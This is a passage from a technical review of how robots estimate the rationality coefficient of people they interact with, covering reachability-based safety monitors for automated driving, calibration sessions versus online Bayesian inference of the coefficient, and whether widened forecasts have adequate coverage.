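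When the cars reach the edge of the tube, the monitor overrides the planner and steers or brakes to avoid a collision. Computing a tube during the drive would take too long, so Tian and colleagues computed tubes for different limits in advance. The robot looks up the one that matches its current belief.

The 0.1% cutoff determines how low β has to fall before the monitor becomes fully cautious. Suppose the robot considers 200 manoeuvres. A driver acting at random would choose each with a probability of 0.5%, while a driver with β = 20 would almost never swerve hard. A hard swerve then passes the cutoff once the robot assigns a probability of more than 20% to the driver acting at random. With more than 1,000 manoeuvres, the robot could discard all of a random driver's options, which is the same problem that a high δ causes in the set-based forecasts. An engineer therefore has to choose the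 cutoff and the number of manoeuvres together.

Returning to the full tube also doesn't restore the worst-case guarantee if the robot is already inside it. In the example above, a robot that merged into a 3-metre gap while it trusted the driver isn't guaranteed to escape if she then accelerates as hard as she can. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, simulated a similar change, although their β described how sharply a vehicle could turn rather than a person's rationality. When the vehicle suddenly lost half its turning ability, the tube grew until it included the vehicle's current state. A controller that promptly switched to the larger tube narrowly avoided a collision, while one that kept the old tube crashed. The escape also depended on the vehicle recovering its turning ability in time.

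### Tests with three kinds of simulated driver

Tian and colleagues tested the monitor in a roundabout merge and a highway lane change. They programmed three kinds of driver. The "modelled" driver played the Stackelberg game rationally and the "noisy" driver played it imperfectly. The "unmodelled" driver kept her controls constant regardless of the robot, as a distracted person might. Each test consisted of 20 interactions, and the researchers compared the Bayesian tube with the full tube:

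| Scenario | Driver | Overrides with full tube | Overrides with Bayesian tube | Gain in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway | Modelled | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

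No collisions occurred, whichever tube the monitor used. With cooperative drivers, the Bayesian monitor intervened far less often than the worst-case monitor, and the robot made better progress. With distracted drivers, the Bayesian monitor intervened almost as often as the worst-case one, as Tian and colleagues intended.

The units of the override figures are unclear. The paper defines them as the average number of time steps during which the safety controller is active, but its discussion describes the fall from 23.3 to 4.7 as about 20% fewer activations. That description makes sense only if the figures are percentages of time steps, with a difference of 18.6 percentage points. Whichever unit is correct, overrides fell by 80%.

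Twenty interactions without a collision are also weak evidence of safety. If the true collision rate were 14%, 20 interactions would still produce no collisions about one time in 20. The modelled driver makes the test easier for the robot, since she follows the same kind of game that the robot uses to interpret her. Each program also kept to one kind of behaviour throughout, so the tests don't show how well the monitor works when a cooperative driver becomes distracted halfway through a merge.

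The robot's planner was deliberately imperfect. It always assumed that the human was a follower with a fixed β, so it sometimes tried to merge in front of drivers who would not make room. The monitor therefore had real mistakes to correct, but the number of overrides depends on the planner as well as the tube.

### Removing β or the interaction

Tian and colleagues then removed one part of the model at a time. In the first ablation, the robot still inferred whether the driver was a leader or a follower but no longer estimated β. With distracted drivers at the roundabout, overrides fell from 41.7 with the complete method to 11.3, and the collision figure rose from 0 to 25. Tian and colleagues define this figure as a number of interactions, but 25 collisions can't happen in 20 interactions. They also call the result a "high collision percentage", so the figure probably means 25%, or five crashes.

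The robot crashed because it interpreted everything the distracted driver did as leading or following. It therefore ruled out controls that she later used, which made the tube too small. Estimating β prevented this, although with so few interactions the true collision rate without it could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The complete method also increased the robot's reward by 9.18%, so the extra caution improved performance even by the planner's own measure.

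In the second ablation, the robot estimated β but modeled the driver as ignoring the robot, much as the drone's model did with a walker. The simulated drivers were the rational, cooperative ones, and they slowed down to let the robot merge. The model could not account for this because slowing down served none of the drivers' goals in the model. The estimate of β therefore stayed low, and the monitor guarded against nearly everything the drivers' cars could do. Overrides came to 24.7, about the same as the 23.3 with the full tube. The complete method earned 29.18% more reward.

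### Replaying recorded traffic

To test with human behaviour, Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of cars. They treated one car in each pair as the robot and computed its tube at every moment from what the other driver had done so far. Both cars kept to their recorded paths, and each replay stopped when the cars entered the tube.

The researchers compared both tubes with a "least-conservative" one, which used the actual range of the driver's controls over the following two seconds. A robot on the road could not compute this tube because it would need to know the driver's future controls. The Bayesian tube was larger on average than the least-conservative tube but considerably smaller than the full one, and it flagged fewer interactions as unsafe than the full tube did. Real drivers entered even the least-conservative tube, so they regularly accept gaps that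 the monitor would classify as unsafe. This may be because the calculation still assumes an opponent who uses her controls to cause a crash, which real drivers rarely do.

In the replay, the method produced smaller tubes around real drivers, but those drivers never encountered a robot that had merged because of a smaller tube. Tian and colleagues also took the recordings from INTERACTION, the dataset they had used to learn the weights in the driver's reward. They don't say whether they excluded the 200 interactions when learning the weights. If they included them, the model may have fitted these drivers better than it would fit new ones.

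### Inferring only whether a driver will yield

A related method infers the driver's role and leaves β fixed. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*, used a neural network to predict the other car's path. They assumed the driver would stay on this path and negotiate only by speeding up or slowing down. The robot considered 200 acceleration profiles and used the driver's recent behaviour to judge whether she was leading or following. It ranked the profiles by probability and guarded against the most likely ones, which together made up 90% of the total probability.

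Researchers replayed 15 recorded interactions at a roundabout, all of which had ended safely. The full tube flagged all 15 as unsafe. A tube based only on the neural network's prediction flagged nine, and a tube that also used the driver's inferred role flagged four. In one interaction, the other driver was slowing down to yield and stopped 6 metres away. The first two tubes made the robot car stop, but the third let it continue.

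In the four interactions this method flagged, the shortest time to collision averaged 2.4 seconds. The researchers treat less than 2 seconds as dangerous, so even these were mostly cautious warnings. But the test contained no dangerous interactions, so it could not show whether the smaller tube would miss one.

The robot learns different things from a driver's role and from her β. If she is likely to yield, the robot can rule out strong acceleration but still has to expect braking. A fall in β makes both more plausible. The role is therefore more useful when the driver is negotiating, which a distracted driver isn't doing. The 90% rule offers some protection against a distracted driver, because the robot keeps more profiles when their probabilities are similar. But with β fixed, her odd behaviour can't make those probabilities any more similar, and the first ablation by Tian, Sun and colleagues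 shows what can happen as a result.

### Widening a neural network's forecast

A bank of precomputed tubes is practical only if the robot needs a limited number of them. Nakamura and Bansal's method could need almost any tube, because it divides the variance of a neural network's forecast by β, and both the forecast and β change from moment to moment. The network, Trajectron++, takes the road layout and the movements of nearby cars as input.

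Nakamura and Bansal therefore trained a second neural network to represent all the tubes at once. They used *forward* reachable tubes, which contain every state the driver could reach in the next three seconds. The network takes the driver's speed and the limits on her steering and acceleration as inputs, so it can give the tube for any level of confidence without a new calculation. This made the problem 14-dimensional, while grid-based methods typically handle no more than six dimensions. Checking a tube for a possible collision took 0.0037 seconds on average.

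The robot sets the limits by keeping only the middle part of the predicted bell curve for each control, which held 7.5% of the probability in the tests. At the lowest β, 0.03, the limits are 5.8 times as wide but still cover only about 41% of the original curve. The tube is wider than one would expect from these figures, because it allows the driver to hold her controls at the limit for the whole three seconds, while a real driver's deviations partly cancel out. Nakamura and Bansal chose 7.5% so that the tubes would resemble those the Trajectron++ developers had obtained by random sampling. Any safety assurance still applies only to drivers who stay within the limits.

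They tested the method on two scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded urban driving. In both, a simulated robot car approached an intersection at 21 metres per second. In one scene, a car made a U-turn from a standstill in the rightmost lane. In the other, a driver ran a stop sign while the cars around her remained stationary, so Trajectron++ predicted that she would too.

| | U-turn | Stop sign |
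|---|---|---|
| Distance to the stop line at the first warning, with β | 52.46 m | 47.8 m |
| Braking needed, with β | 4.2 m/s² | 4.61 m/s² |
| Distance at the first warning, without β | 10.49 m | 5.83 m |
| Outcome without β | Collision | Collision |

Estimating β gave the robot about two more seconds in each scene, enough to stop before the line. At that speed, stopping takes 22 metres even at the maximum braking of 10 metres per second squared, so both warnings without β came too late. One caption in the paper gives 37.3 metres instead of 47.8 for the stop-sign scene, but 47.8 matches the reported braking.

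Nakamura and Bansal picked these scenes because Trajectron++ was likely to fail in them, and they tuned the lowest value of β by hand until the robot was safe in both without being too cautious. The results therefore show that the method can work, but not how it performs on scenes it wasn't tuned for or how often the robot would brake for no reason on an ordinary drive. The other drivers' movements were recorded in advance, so they could not react to the robot.

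When the researchers raised the lowest value of β, the robot's confidence in the network fell just as quickly but took longer to recover. The slower recovery follows from Bayes' rule. If a driver does exactly what the network predicts, her action is 33 times as probable under β = 1 as under β = 0.03, but only 13 times as probable under β = 1 as under β = 0.075. With the higher minimum, each well-predicted action is therefore weaker evidence that the network is working again. Raising the lowest β to narrow the widest forecast thus also keeps the robot cautious for longer.

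*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines forward and backward tubes. Its system first checks whether two cars are outside the worst-case backward tube and, if they are, treats them as safe regardless of the forecast. Otherwise, it estimates the probability of a collision from a forecast that widens when the other car moves unexpectedly. Unlike the Bayesian tube, the worst-case check never shrinks, so an error in the estimated confidence can matter only when the cars are already close enough for the worst case to be dangerous. Wang and colleagues tested the system on recorded and simulated highway traffic.

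### How real drivers respond to automated cars

These tests do not establish whether people respond to an automated car as the models assume. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) used data from 50 licensed drivers in New York City. They wore virtual-reality headsets and used a steering wheel and pedals to cross an intersection with yield signs. An automated car adjusted its speed during the approach so that both cars would arrive at about the same time. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and a "contingent" version imitated how human drivers had negotiated the intersection with each other.

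The published counts show how much the car's behaviour affected who went first:

| Automated car | Trials | Human driver crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |
| Contingent | 200 | 58% |
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |

The cars' programming explains much of this difference, but the participants' driving changed too. In one scenario where the automated car crossed first, participants braked when the yielding and contingent versions came close. With the version that never yielded, they accelerated, apparently because they expected it to be out of the way soon. A model that leaves out the other car's behaviour might lower β because this acceleration looks reckless, although it was a reasonable response.

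Broaddus and colleagues described these reactions with *response maps*, formulas that predict how hard a driver accelerates or brakes from the positions of both cars. Each map uses three seconds of movement, ending half a second before the driver's action to allow for her reaction time. The maps don't assume that drivers choose well, so they contain neither a reward nor a β. The researchers divided the trials by scenario, type of car and who crossed first, and had enough data for 31 of the 42 groups. In 19 of these, the map showed drivers braking as the automated car approached and accelerating once it had passed, as expected.

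Broaddus and colleagues judge the fit to be good because every map had a mean squared error below 1, out of a maximum of 4. This is weak evidence of a good fit, because they measured acceleration on a scale from −1 to 1, and a map that always predicted zero would also have an error of at most 1. The study's evidence that drivers adapt to different automated cars is stronger than its evidence that these maps can predict an individual driver. The study also supports including interaction in the model, as Tian, Sun and colleagues did, but it does not test whether people really act as leaders and followers.

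### Estimating drivers' limits from their driving

Several recent studies fit a rationality coefficient to human driving, but they do so afterwards, using a whole set of recordings. For example, *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) estimates six coefficients, one for each combination of two roles and three types of interaction, together with 216 parameters for what drivers value. The scale ambiguity applies here too, so the recordings can't determine the overall size of the coefficients. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) uses a rationality coefficient to predict when drivers cut in. In its model, a leader anticipates a follower's imperfect response.

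*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) lets the coefficient vary with a car's distance from the point where the two paths cross. The fitted value rises as one of the two cars approaches that point, but for the other car it peaks 12 metres away. These are averages over all the drivers in the dataset, but they suggest that a β estimated early in an encounter may be wrong a few seconds later, even for a typical driver.

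*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) does update a noisy-rational model during the interaction, over 20 consecutive merges with the same driver. The driver is again a program, but the researchers made it adapt in a more complicated way than the robot's model allows, so the test is harder than one in which the robot's model is correct.

The closest work with human drivers replaces β with specific human limits. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the first seconds after an automated car hands control back to its driver. It estimates how inaccurately the driver perceives distances, how strongly she avoids objects approaching fast, and how long she takes to act. A filter keeps 20 candidate combinations of these parameters, simulates driving with each, and compares the results with the last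 half second of her actual driving. A late reaction and a misjudged distance would both lower β, but in this model they can affect different parameters and lead to different predictions.

Forty-one people each completed 32 takeovers in a full-size simulator. They were travelling at 100 kilometres per hour toward roadworks, and in some trials they were reading, watching a video or playing a phone game. The researchers later ran their model on 200 recorded takeovers that had ended in a collision. It gave at least one second's warning in 80.5% of them, compared with 12% for a model of a near-rational driver and 19.5% for a forecast that every car would keep its speed and direction.

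All 200 takeovers ended in a collision, so a system that warned constantly would have scored 100%, and the test does not measure false alarms. The comparison also doesn't include a model with the same human limits held fixed, so the advantage may come from modelling these limits at all rather than from updating them for each driver. The computation was so demanding that the researchers tested only 57.3% of the recorded collisions, and this demand could also make the method hard to use in a moving car.

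Sun and colleagues also compared the inferred parameters with eye-tracking data. None of the studies of β described so far checks its estimates against a separate measurement of the person. On average, more than 75% of the periods in which the model inferred unusually poor perception overlapped with a period of abnormal gaze. But about half of the periods of abnormal gaze did not overlap with a period of poor inferred perception. Many of the matches could also have occurred by chance, because the researchers counted any overlap as a match and classed the lowest 10% and highest 25% of values on their measures of gaze spread as abnormal.

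## Fitting the coefficient in a separate session or during the interaction

In a calibration session, the experimenter knows the reward and can judge the person's choices against it, which a robot watching a stranger cannot do. In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a β fitted in such a session helps a robot later learn what the same person wants.

### How a session produces a value

Let r′ be the known reward, and suppose the person picks option c from a set of options. Under the noisy-rational model, the logarithm of the probability of that choice is:

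β r′(c) − log Σ exp(β r′(c̃))

The sum is over all the options c̃ she could have picked. The experimenter adds up this expression for all her choices and takes the β that gives the largest total, which is the β that makes her choices most probable.

At that β, the average reward the model predicts equals the average reward she earned. Suppose she takes 20 steps in the three-action example: 14 toward the goal, four sideways and two away. Her average is −0.4, and the fitted β is about 1.06, with a standard error of about 0.35. If all 20 steps had gone toward the goal, the total would keep rising with β, so there would be no best value and the session would show only that her β is high.

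Ghosal and colleagues fitted a separate β to each of three forms of feedback, because someone may find it hard to steer a robot but easy to see which of two paths is better. In a *demonstration*, the person does the task herself, and each step counts as a choice. In a *comparison*, she picks the better of two paths. If one path is worth two points more, she picks it 88% of the time at β = 1 and 55% of the time at β = 0.1. In an *e-stop* (emergency stop), she watches the robot follow a path and decides when to halt it.

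Most of the experiments used a grid of 10 by 10 coloured squares, with a reward for each of the four colours. These four rewards formed a vector of length 1, which fixed their scale because behaviour alone does not determine it. The simulations fitted β to 20 responses, five for each of four known reward functions. The robot then used this β to infer an unknown reward function from five further responses. When the simulated people followed the noisy-rational model, the average error in the fitted β was between 0.048 and 0.06, depending on the form of feedback.

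### How much the fitted value helped

Ghosal and colleagues measured the result as *regret*, where 0 means the robot does as well as if it knew the true reward and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. In one simulation, the people were shortsighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moments of a path. Regret was 0.37 with the default β of 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the two biases. The standard errors were about 0.1.

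The default of β = 1 matched the noise level used to simulate the people, but the fitted value worked better because their biases made their choices worse than noise alone would have. Even when the reward is known, the fitted β is the value that brings the noisy-rational model closest to the person's behavior, so it can reflect other kinds of mistakes as well as carelessness.

Fitting β didn't help when the simulated people were too optimistic about the chance of good outcomes. The best β for these people also varied more from one reward to another, so a value fitted in a separate session would carry over poorly to a new task. For shortsighted simulated people, the best β hardly varied across rewards.

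Seven people aged 21 to 58 took part in the user study. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers then held out one reward at a time, fitted β to the data for the other four, and tested how well the robot could infer the fifth, for a total of 35 tests. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult. Participants steered with arrow keys at six steps a second and kept sliding in the same direction if they pressed nothing. They could take as long as they liked over the comparisons.

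Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where participants chose almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which form of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). A robot that assumes the same β for both forms cannot account for these participants' comparisons being more reliable than their demonstrations.

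The study had only seven participants, and five tests from the same person are not independent. If the analysis treated all 35 tests as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence. Participants also did everything in one sitting with the same interface, so the study doesn't show that a fitted β would still hold a week later or in another task.

The benefit of fitting β to each person may come partly from replacing a bad default of 1. In simulations with shortsighted people, a default of 0.5 came much closer than 1 to the fitted value's performance, and a default of 5 did worse than 1. A single β fitted to the whole group could also replace a bad default, but the user study didn't test this.

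Ghosal and colleagues also ran a driving test, in which a car on a three-lane road had to learn to prefer certain lanes and avoid crashes. Fitting β also improved the learned reward here, but the feedback came from simulated people with the same two biases. The calibration in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) used human participants in a driving simulator. Participants corrected pre-recorded drives toward a large orange ball, and the researchers used the corrections to learn a *personalized embedding*, a list of numbers describing each participant, instead of a single β. Participants drove for a while beforehand so that unfamiliar controls would distort their corrections less.

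### When a session is impractical

Ghosal and colleagues describe their procedure as "purposefully simple" and leave open how a robot should obtain β in practice. One obstacle is time, since they planned about 45 minutes for each participant. A person walking at 1 metre per second crosses the drone's test room in less than four seconds, and a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot once will not have completed a questionnaire beforehand.

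Her behaviour may also change after the session. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), which introduces software for experiments on human feedback, lists influences that could make the same person's feedback better or worse, including the task, her knowledge of it, the robot's progress in training and the mental effort required. The paper proposes these as subjects for experiments but doesn't measure them. A person probably has a lower β when tired or distracted than when rested, but the user study by Ghosal and colleagues can't show this. All participants gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, so the study can't separate any effect of practice or fatigue from the effect of the form of feedback.

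An estimate of β can be too low if it is fitted before the person has learned the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who is still finding out what her options are worth. She chooses by the noisy-rational formula with a constant β, but applies it to her current estimate of the reward, which gets closer to the true reward over time. An experimenter who scored her early choices against the true reward would count her ignorance as noise, and the fitted β would be too low for predicting her choices once she had learned the task.

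Fitting the coefficient in a separate session is hardest when nobody can state the task's reward. In the coloured grid, the experimenter can display the points. But nobody knows how many metres of detour a pedestrian would accept to avoid brushing past a stranger, or how a driver weighs a small risk of a crash against arriving late. An experimenter could invent reward values for these, but the session would then measure how well people follow a score. People might also follow it differently in a simulator, where a crash doesn't hurt them.

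### Averaging over unknown rewards

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that one could also fit β without telling people what to want. The experimenter would start with a probability for each possible reward and average over them:

P(choices | β) = Σ P(r) P(choices | r, β)

The fitted β is the one that makes this average largest. The calculation is easy to write down, but it changes what β measures.

Suppose a person chooses between A and B, and the experimenter knows only that one of them is worth one point more to her. To the experimenter, her first choice is equally likely to be A or B whatever her β is, so it provides no information about β. If she faces the same pair again, she repeats her choice 61% of the time at β = 1 and 91% of the time at β = 3, so a repeated choice is evidence of a high β. In a session where the experimenter knows that A is better, even the first choice is informative,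 because she picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3.

Averaging therefore measures how consistent the person's choices are, while a separate session measures how good they are. If she misunderstands the question and always picks the worse option, her estimated β is zero from the session but high from averaging. Averaging also requires the experimenter to fix the size of the rewards in advance because of the scale ambiguity.

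### What online inference needs instead

Online inference makes demands of its own:

| | Calibration session | Online inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The experimenter chooses it | Designers write it or learn it from earlier data |
| Values of β | Any value | Usually a short list |
| Choices the person faces | The experimenter selects them | Whatever the situation offers |
| How long β must stay valid | From the session until the robot uses it | The next few seconds |

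Fisac and colleagues state that the robot must already have a suitable reward, which designers can write themselves or learn from earlier demonstrations. For the walking experiments, they wrote the reward and listed the possible goals by hand. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* measures rationality in levels of reasoning instead of β, but its simulation also fixes the person's costs and computes her five possible strategies before the interaction begins.

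Tian and colleagues learned the driver's reward from recorded traffic, so β was partly calibrated on many other drivers, without a session with the driver the robot met. They used the maximum-entropy method from the taxi study, which has no separate β, so the size of the learned weights already reflects how noisy the recorded drivers were. Unless the researchers rescaled the weights afterwards, β = 1 describes a driver about as noisy as those in the recordings. The other two values on their list, 0.1 and 20, describe a much noisier driver and a much more precise one.

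The list also needs a value close to the true one. Suppose the robot in the three-action example considers 0.1, 1 and 10 and uses no reset, while the person's true β is 4. In the long run, the robot will be nearly certain of β = 10 most of the time. It will then expect her to step sideways or away 0.005% of the time, though she does so 1.8% of the time. If her true β were 3, the robot would settle on β = 1 and expect such steps 33% of the time instead of the true 5%. A small difference between two people can therefore determine whether the forecast is far too narrow or far too wide. The ten or so values that Fisac and colleagues used would reduce these errors.

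The person's choices also have to provide information about β. An experimenter can select questions for this purpose, but a robot behind someone in a narrow corridor has to wait until she reaches a place where a careless person would act differently from a careful one.

Finally, the fitted β must remain valid long enough for the robot to use it. This is easier with online inference, because β only has to remain valid until the next few observations correct it. A value fitted in a separate session may have to remain valid for weeks and in a different task.

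### Learning a reward and predicting a movement

Fitting β in a separate session and estimating it with an online filter also serve different purposes. Ghosal and colleagues want a stable β so that a robot can infer someone's preferences from her choices, some of which are mistakes. The drone and the robot car need a current β to predict where someone will be in two seconds.

When the woman in the drone's room swerves around the spill, predicting her movement and learning her preferences call for different values of β. A low β is useful for prediction because the drone then gives her more space. But her swerve is also the best available evidence that she dislikes walking on wet floors, and a robot trying to learn her preferences with a low β would treat it as mostly noise.

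Ghosal and colleagues similarly say that the online studies assume a person follows the noisy-rational model with a high β, and use a low estimate to detect that this assumption has failed. When the drone keeps its distance from the woman at the spill, we can conclude that its estimate of β fell in time, but not that the estimate accurately measures how carefully she chooses.

Underestimating the rationality coefficient β does less harm in reward learning than overestimating it. Suppose a person slips and picks an option worth two points less to her than the alternative. If the robot assumes β = 0.1, this choice has a probability of 45% under the true reward, so one slip is only weak evidence against that reward. If the robot assumes β = 10, the probability is about two in a billion, and the robot practically rules out the true reward. Simulations by Ghosal and colleagues show the same asymmetry.

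They also offer a proof that if a person never makes mistakes, no other reward makes her choices more probable than the true reward does, whatever β the robot assumes. The proof leaves out the sum in the noisy-rational formula, and the claim isn't true in general. If her choice scores one point higher than the alternative under the true reward and two points higher under a false one, the false reward makes that choice more probable at every β above zero. A low β still keeps the robot from becoming too sure of either reward.

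Underestimating β can matter more when the robot chooses what to ask. In one simulation, β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for e-stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. Using the correct values to choose the questions improved the result more than using them to interpret the answers. An online estimate from someone's walking would not provide these values, because it does not measure how reliably that person compares two paths on a screen.

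However, reward learning doesn't always need one stable β per person. Standard methods for learning a reward from people's choices between two model outputs use one fixed β for all choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. As in online inference, β varies with the situation, but the purpose is still to learn what people want.

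### Starting with a session and revising it online

The two methods can be combined by using a separate session to set the robot's initial belief about β, then revising that belief with observations made during the interaction. Metz and colleagues raise the possibility of calibrating estimates of feedback quality against a known reward, and the result could serve as the initial belief. Nakamura and Bansal's filter would not need to change, because its reset already moves the belief back toward the initial one after every observation. With a session, the reset would move the belief toward an estimate for this person instead of a uniform distribution.

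In the three-action example, suppose a session leads the robot to start with a belief of 90% in β = 10 and 5% in each of the other two values. With a reset rate of 10%, this changes the forecasts as follows:

| | Even initial belief | Initial belief from a session |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a step toward the goal after a long run of such steps | 93.6% | 99.1% |
| The same chance after one sideways step | 55% | 58% |
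| Steps toward the goal before β = 10 overtakes β = 1 again | 6 | 3 |

The robot becomes more confident while the person behaves as usual and regains its confidence sooner after a detour, but it still reacts almost as strongly to the detour. The combination therefore eases the trade-off in choosing a reset rate, as long as the data from the separate session still describe her behavior.

If it doesn't, the robot becomes confident too easily. Suppose she is now so distracted that she moves almost at random, with a β of 0.1. After the sideways step, she happens to take two steps toward the goal. The robot with the session belief then puts the chance of a third such step at 77%, and the robot that started evenly puts it at 66%. The true chance is 37%.

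A separate session could also help the robot interpret a low estimate of β. If someone walked very directly in the session and her β suddenly falls during the interaction, the robot's model is more likely to be missing an obstacle or goal than she is to have become careless. The same estimate would be unremarkable for someone whose β was already low in the session. Bobu and colleagues made a similar comparison possible for a group by establishing what counted as a low β. To make the comparison for one person, the robot would need a session with the same reward, on the same scale, as the interaction, such as walking to assigned places in an empty room.

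For strangers, recordings of other people could replace the session. Researchers could fit a β to each recorded walk and use the distribution of these values as the initial belief about the next person. A robot that sees the same people repeatedly, for example in an office, could calibrate itself without asking them to do anything. After someone arrives, the robot could fit β to her whole path, using the place she reached as her goal, though it would still be assuming that she wanted the shortest route.

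It is unknown how much any of this would help, because neither Fisac and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues estimated β both ways for the same people or combined the two methods. To test this directly, researchers could have people walk to assigned goals on one day and return on another, when the room contains obstacles and destinations missing from the robot's model. They would then compare the probability each method assigned to the steps people took. The estimate from the first day should help most in the first few seconds, when the filter has little data, and online updating should help most after something unexpected happens.

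## Do the widened predictions contain what people do?

A robot might mark a region on its map and predict a 90% chance that a person will be inside it in two seconds. One forecast can't show whether 90% was right, but over many such forecasts, the person should be inside the region about 90% of the time. The share of cases in which the person is inside is the forecast's *coverage*, and a forecast is calibrated in the statistical sense if its coverage matches the stated probability. *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings* (2023) sets the same requirement for prediction intervals in general.

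Even after a calibration session finds the best-fitting β for a person, the 90% regions can miss her far more than 10% of the time if the rest of the model is wrong about her. A region that fills the room always contains her, so researchers need to report the area of the regions along with their coverage. They can also use a likelihood score, the average logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the place where she went. This score is higher for forecasts that are narrow and right, but it doesn't show whether the 90% regions contain her 90% of the time.

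### What the studies measured

Four of the main studies that estimate β during the interaction report neither coverage nor a likelihood score:

| Study | Setting | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Walking | Smallest distance, travel time |
| Lu and colleagues | Walking | Computing time, robot speed, some near misses |
| Tian and colleagues | Driving | Collisions, overrides, the robot's reward, size of the tube |
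| Nakamura and Bansal | Driving | Distance at the first warning, braking, collisions |

Bajcsy's thesis counts how often forecasts contained a walker's whole path, but the walkers were simulated and the forecasts did not use an online estimate of β.

Fisac and colleagues could have measured how often their forecasts contained what people did, because their 48 recordings show where each person went after every forecast. Tian and colleagues came close to measuring this when they replayed traffic and found that the inferred tube was larger on average than the one based on the driver's actual controls. But the average could be larger even if the inferred tube was much too large in 190 of the 200 interactions and too small in the other ten. They could have checked for this by counting how often the driver's actual controls stayed within the inferred limits.

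Nakamura and Bansal's method doesn't give a probability that its tubes will contain the driver's path, so it isn't clear what coverage to compare the result with. The tubes probably contain the path much more often than the 7.5% used to set the control limits.

### Why an absence of collisions is not enough

A person can leave the predicted region without going anywhere near the robot. Suppose a robot's 90% regions contain people only 60% of the time, and one miss in 20 leads to a collision. The robot then collides in 2% of encounters and has about a two in three chance of completing 20 encounters without a collision, so 20 safe encounters are weak evidence about whether its regions are the right size. In a shared room, people may also step out of the robot's way and prevent collisions that would otherwise have resulted from its forecasts.

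Good coverage doesn't ensure safety. A calibrated 90% region misses the person 10% of the time, and even when it contains her, the robot may have no way to avoid her. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which predicts the space that moving objects will occupy, notes that its coverage guarantee doesn't imply that the robot has a feasible response.

The same work notes that its guarantee is an average over many movements and may not hold in a particular scene. This matters for a robot that relies on β to handle unusual behaviour. Suppose its 90% regions contain people 95% of the time when they walk as expected but only 45% of the time during detours. If a tenth of the forecasts fall during detours, overall coverage is exactly 90%, so the robot looks perfectly calibrated even though its regions miss people 55% of the time during the detours that β is supposed to detect. To find this problem,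 researchers would have to measure coverage separately for the seconds after a person departs from the model.

### A person who walks straight to an unknown goal

A forecast at β = 0 does not cover everything the person might do, because it treats them as a random walker, whose steps partly cancel out.

Suppose the model has the person walk at 1 metre per second and choose a new random direction every second. Because the directions are independent, her average squared distance from the start grows by one square metre per step. After nine seconds, she is typically √9 = 3 metres away. If a two-dimensional bell curve approximates her position, the radius of the circle that contains her 95% of the time is:

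√(−ln 0.05 × 9) ≈ 5.2 metres

By then, a real person walking straight to a goal unknown to the robot is 9 metres away, nearly 4 metres outside the circle. Under the bell curve, the chance that she has gone at least that far is about 1 in 8,000, so the prediction almost rules out her actual position even though the robot no longer treats its model of her as reliable.

Lowering β makes the predicted motion more random but doesn't add new goals. The random walker ends up 9 metres away only if she picks the same direction nine times in a row, whereas someone with a destination chooses it once. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* addresses this independence between choices by using a probability distribution over policies (ways of behaving), so that a person who has acted oddly is likely to continue in the same way. This is harder to compute than the noisy-rational formula, and the paper tests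 it in Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, not on people crossing a room.

A shorter forecast makes the problem smaller. After three seconds, the 95% circle has a radius of about 2.8 metres, and the straight walker is only 0.2 metres outside it. The number of turns also matters. Lu and colleagues forecast three seconds ahead in half-second steps. If a random walker chose a new direction at each of the six steps, the radius would be about 2.1 metres, and the straight walker would be 0.9 metres outside. As a rough rule, the straight walker ends up outside the 95% circle when the random walker chooses more than three directions, however short each step is.

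Set-based prediction avoids the problem if it keeps every direction, because it then includes a person who walks in the same direction at every step. After nine seconds, the predicted disc has a radius of 9 metres and an area of 254 square metres, three times that of the 95% circle. The tubes in the driving studies work similarly. When β is low, Tian and colleagues' monitor allows for a driver who holds an extreme control for the whole two seconds, so its tube still contains a steady turn or acceleration.

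### When every value of β is wrong

More observations don't necessarily improve coverage. Bayes' rule compares the candidate values of β only with one another, so even if all of them describe the person badly, the belief concentrates over time on the value that gives her actions the highest average log-probability.

In the three-action example, suppose a person steps toward her goal 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time, perhaps because she keeps turning back to check on a child. She never steps sideways. No β predicts this, since the model always considers a sideways step more likely than a step away. If the robot starts with equal belief in 0.1, 1 and 10 and sees 16 steps toward the goal and four away, its belief in β = 1 reaches 99%. It then makes these forecasts:

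| | Toward the goal | Sideways | Away |
|---|---|---|---|
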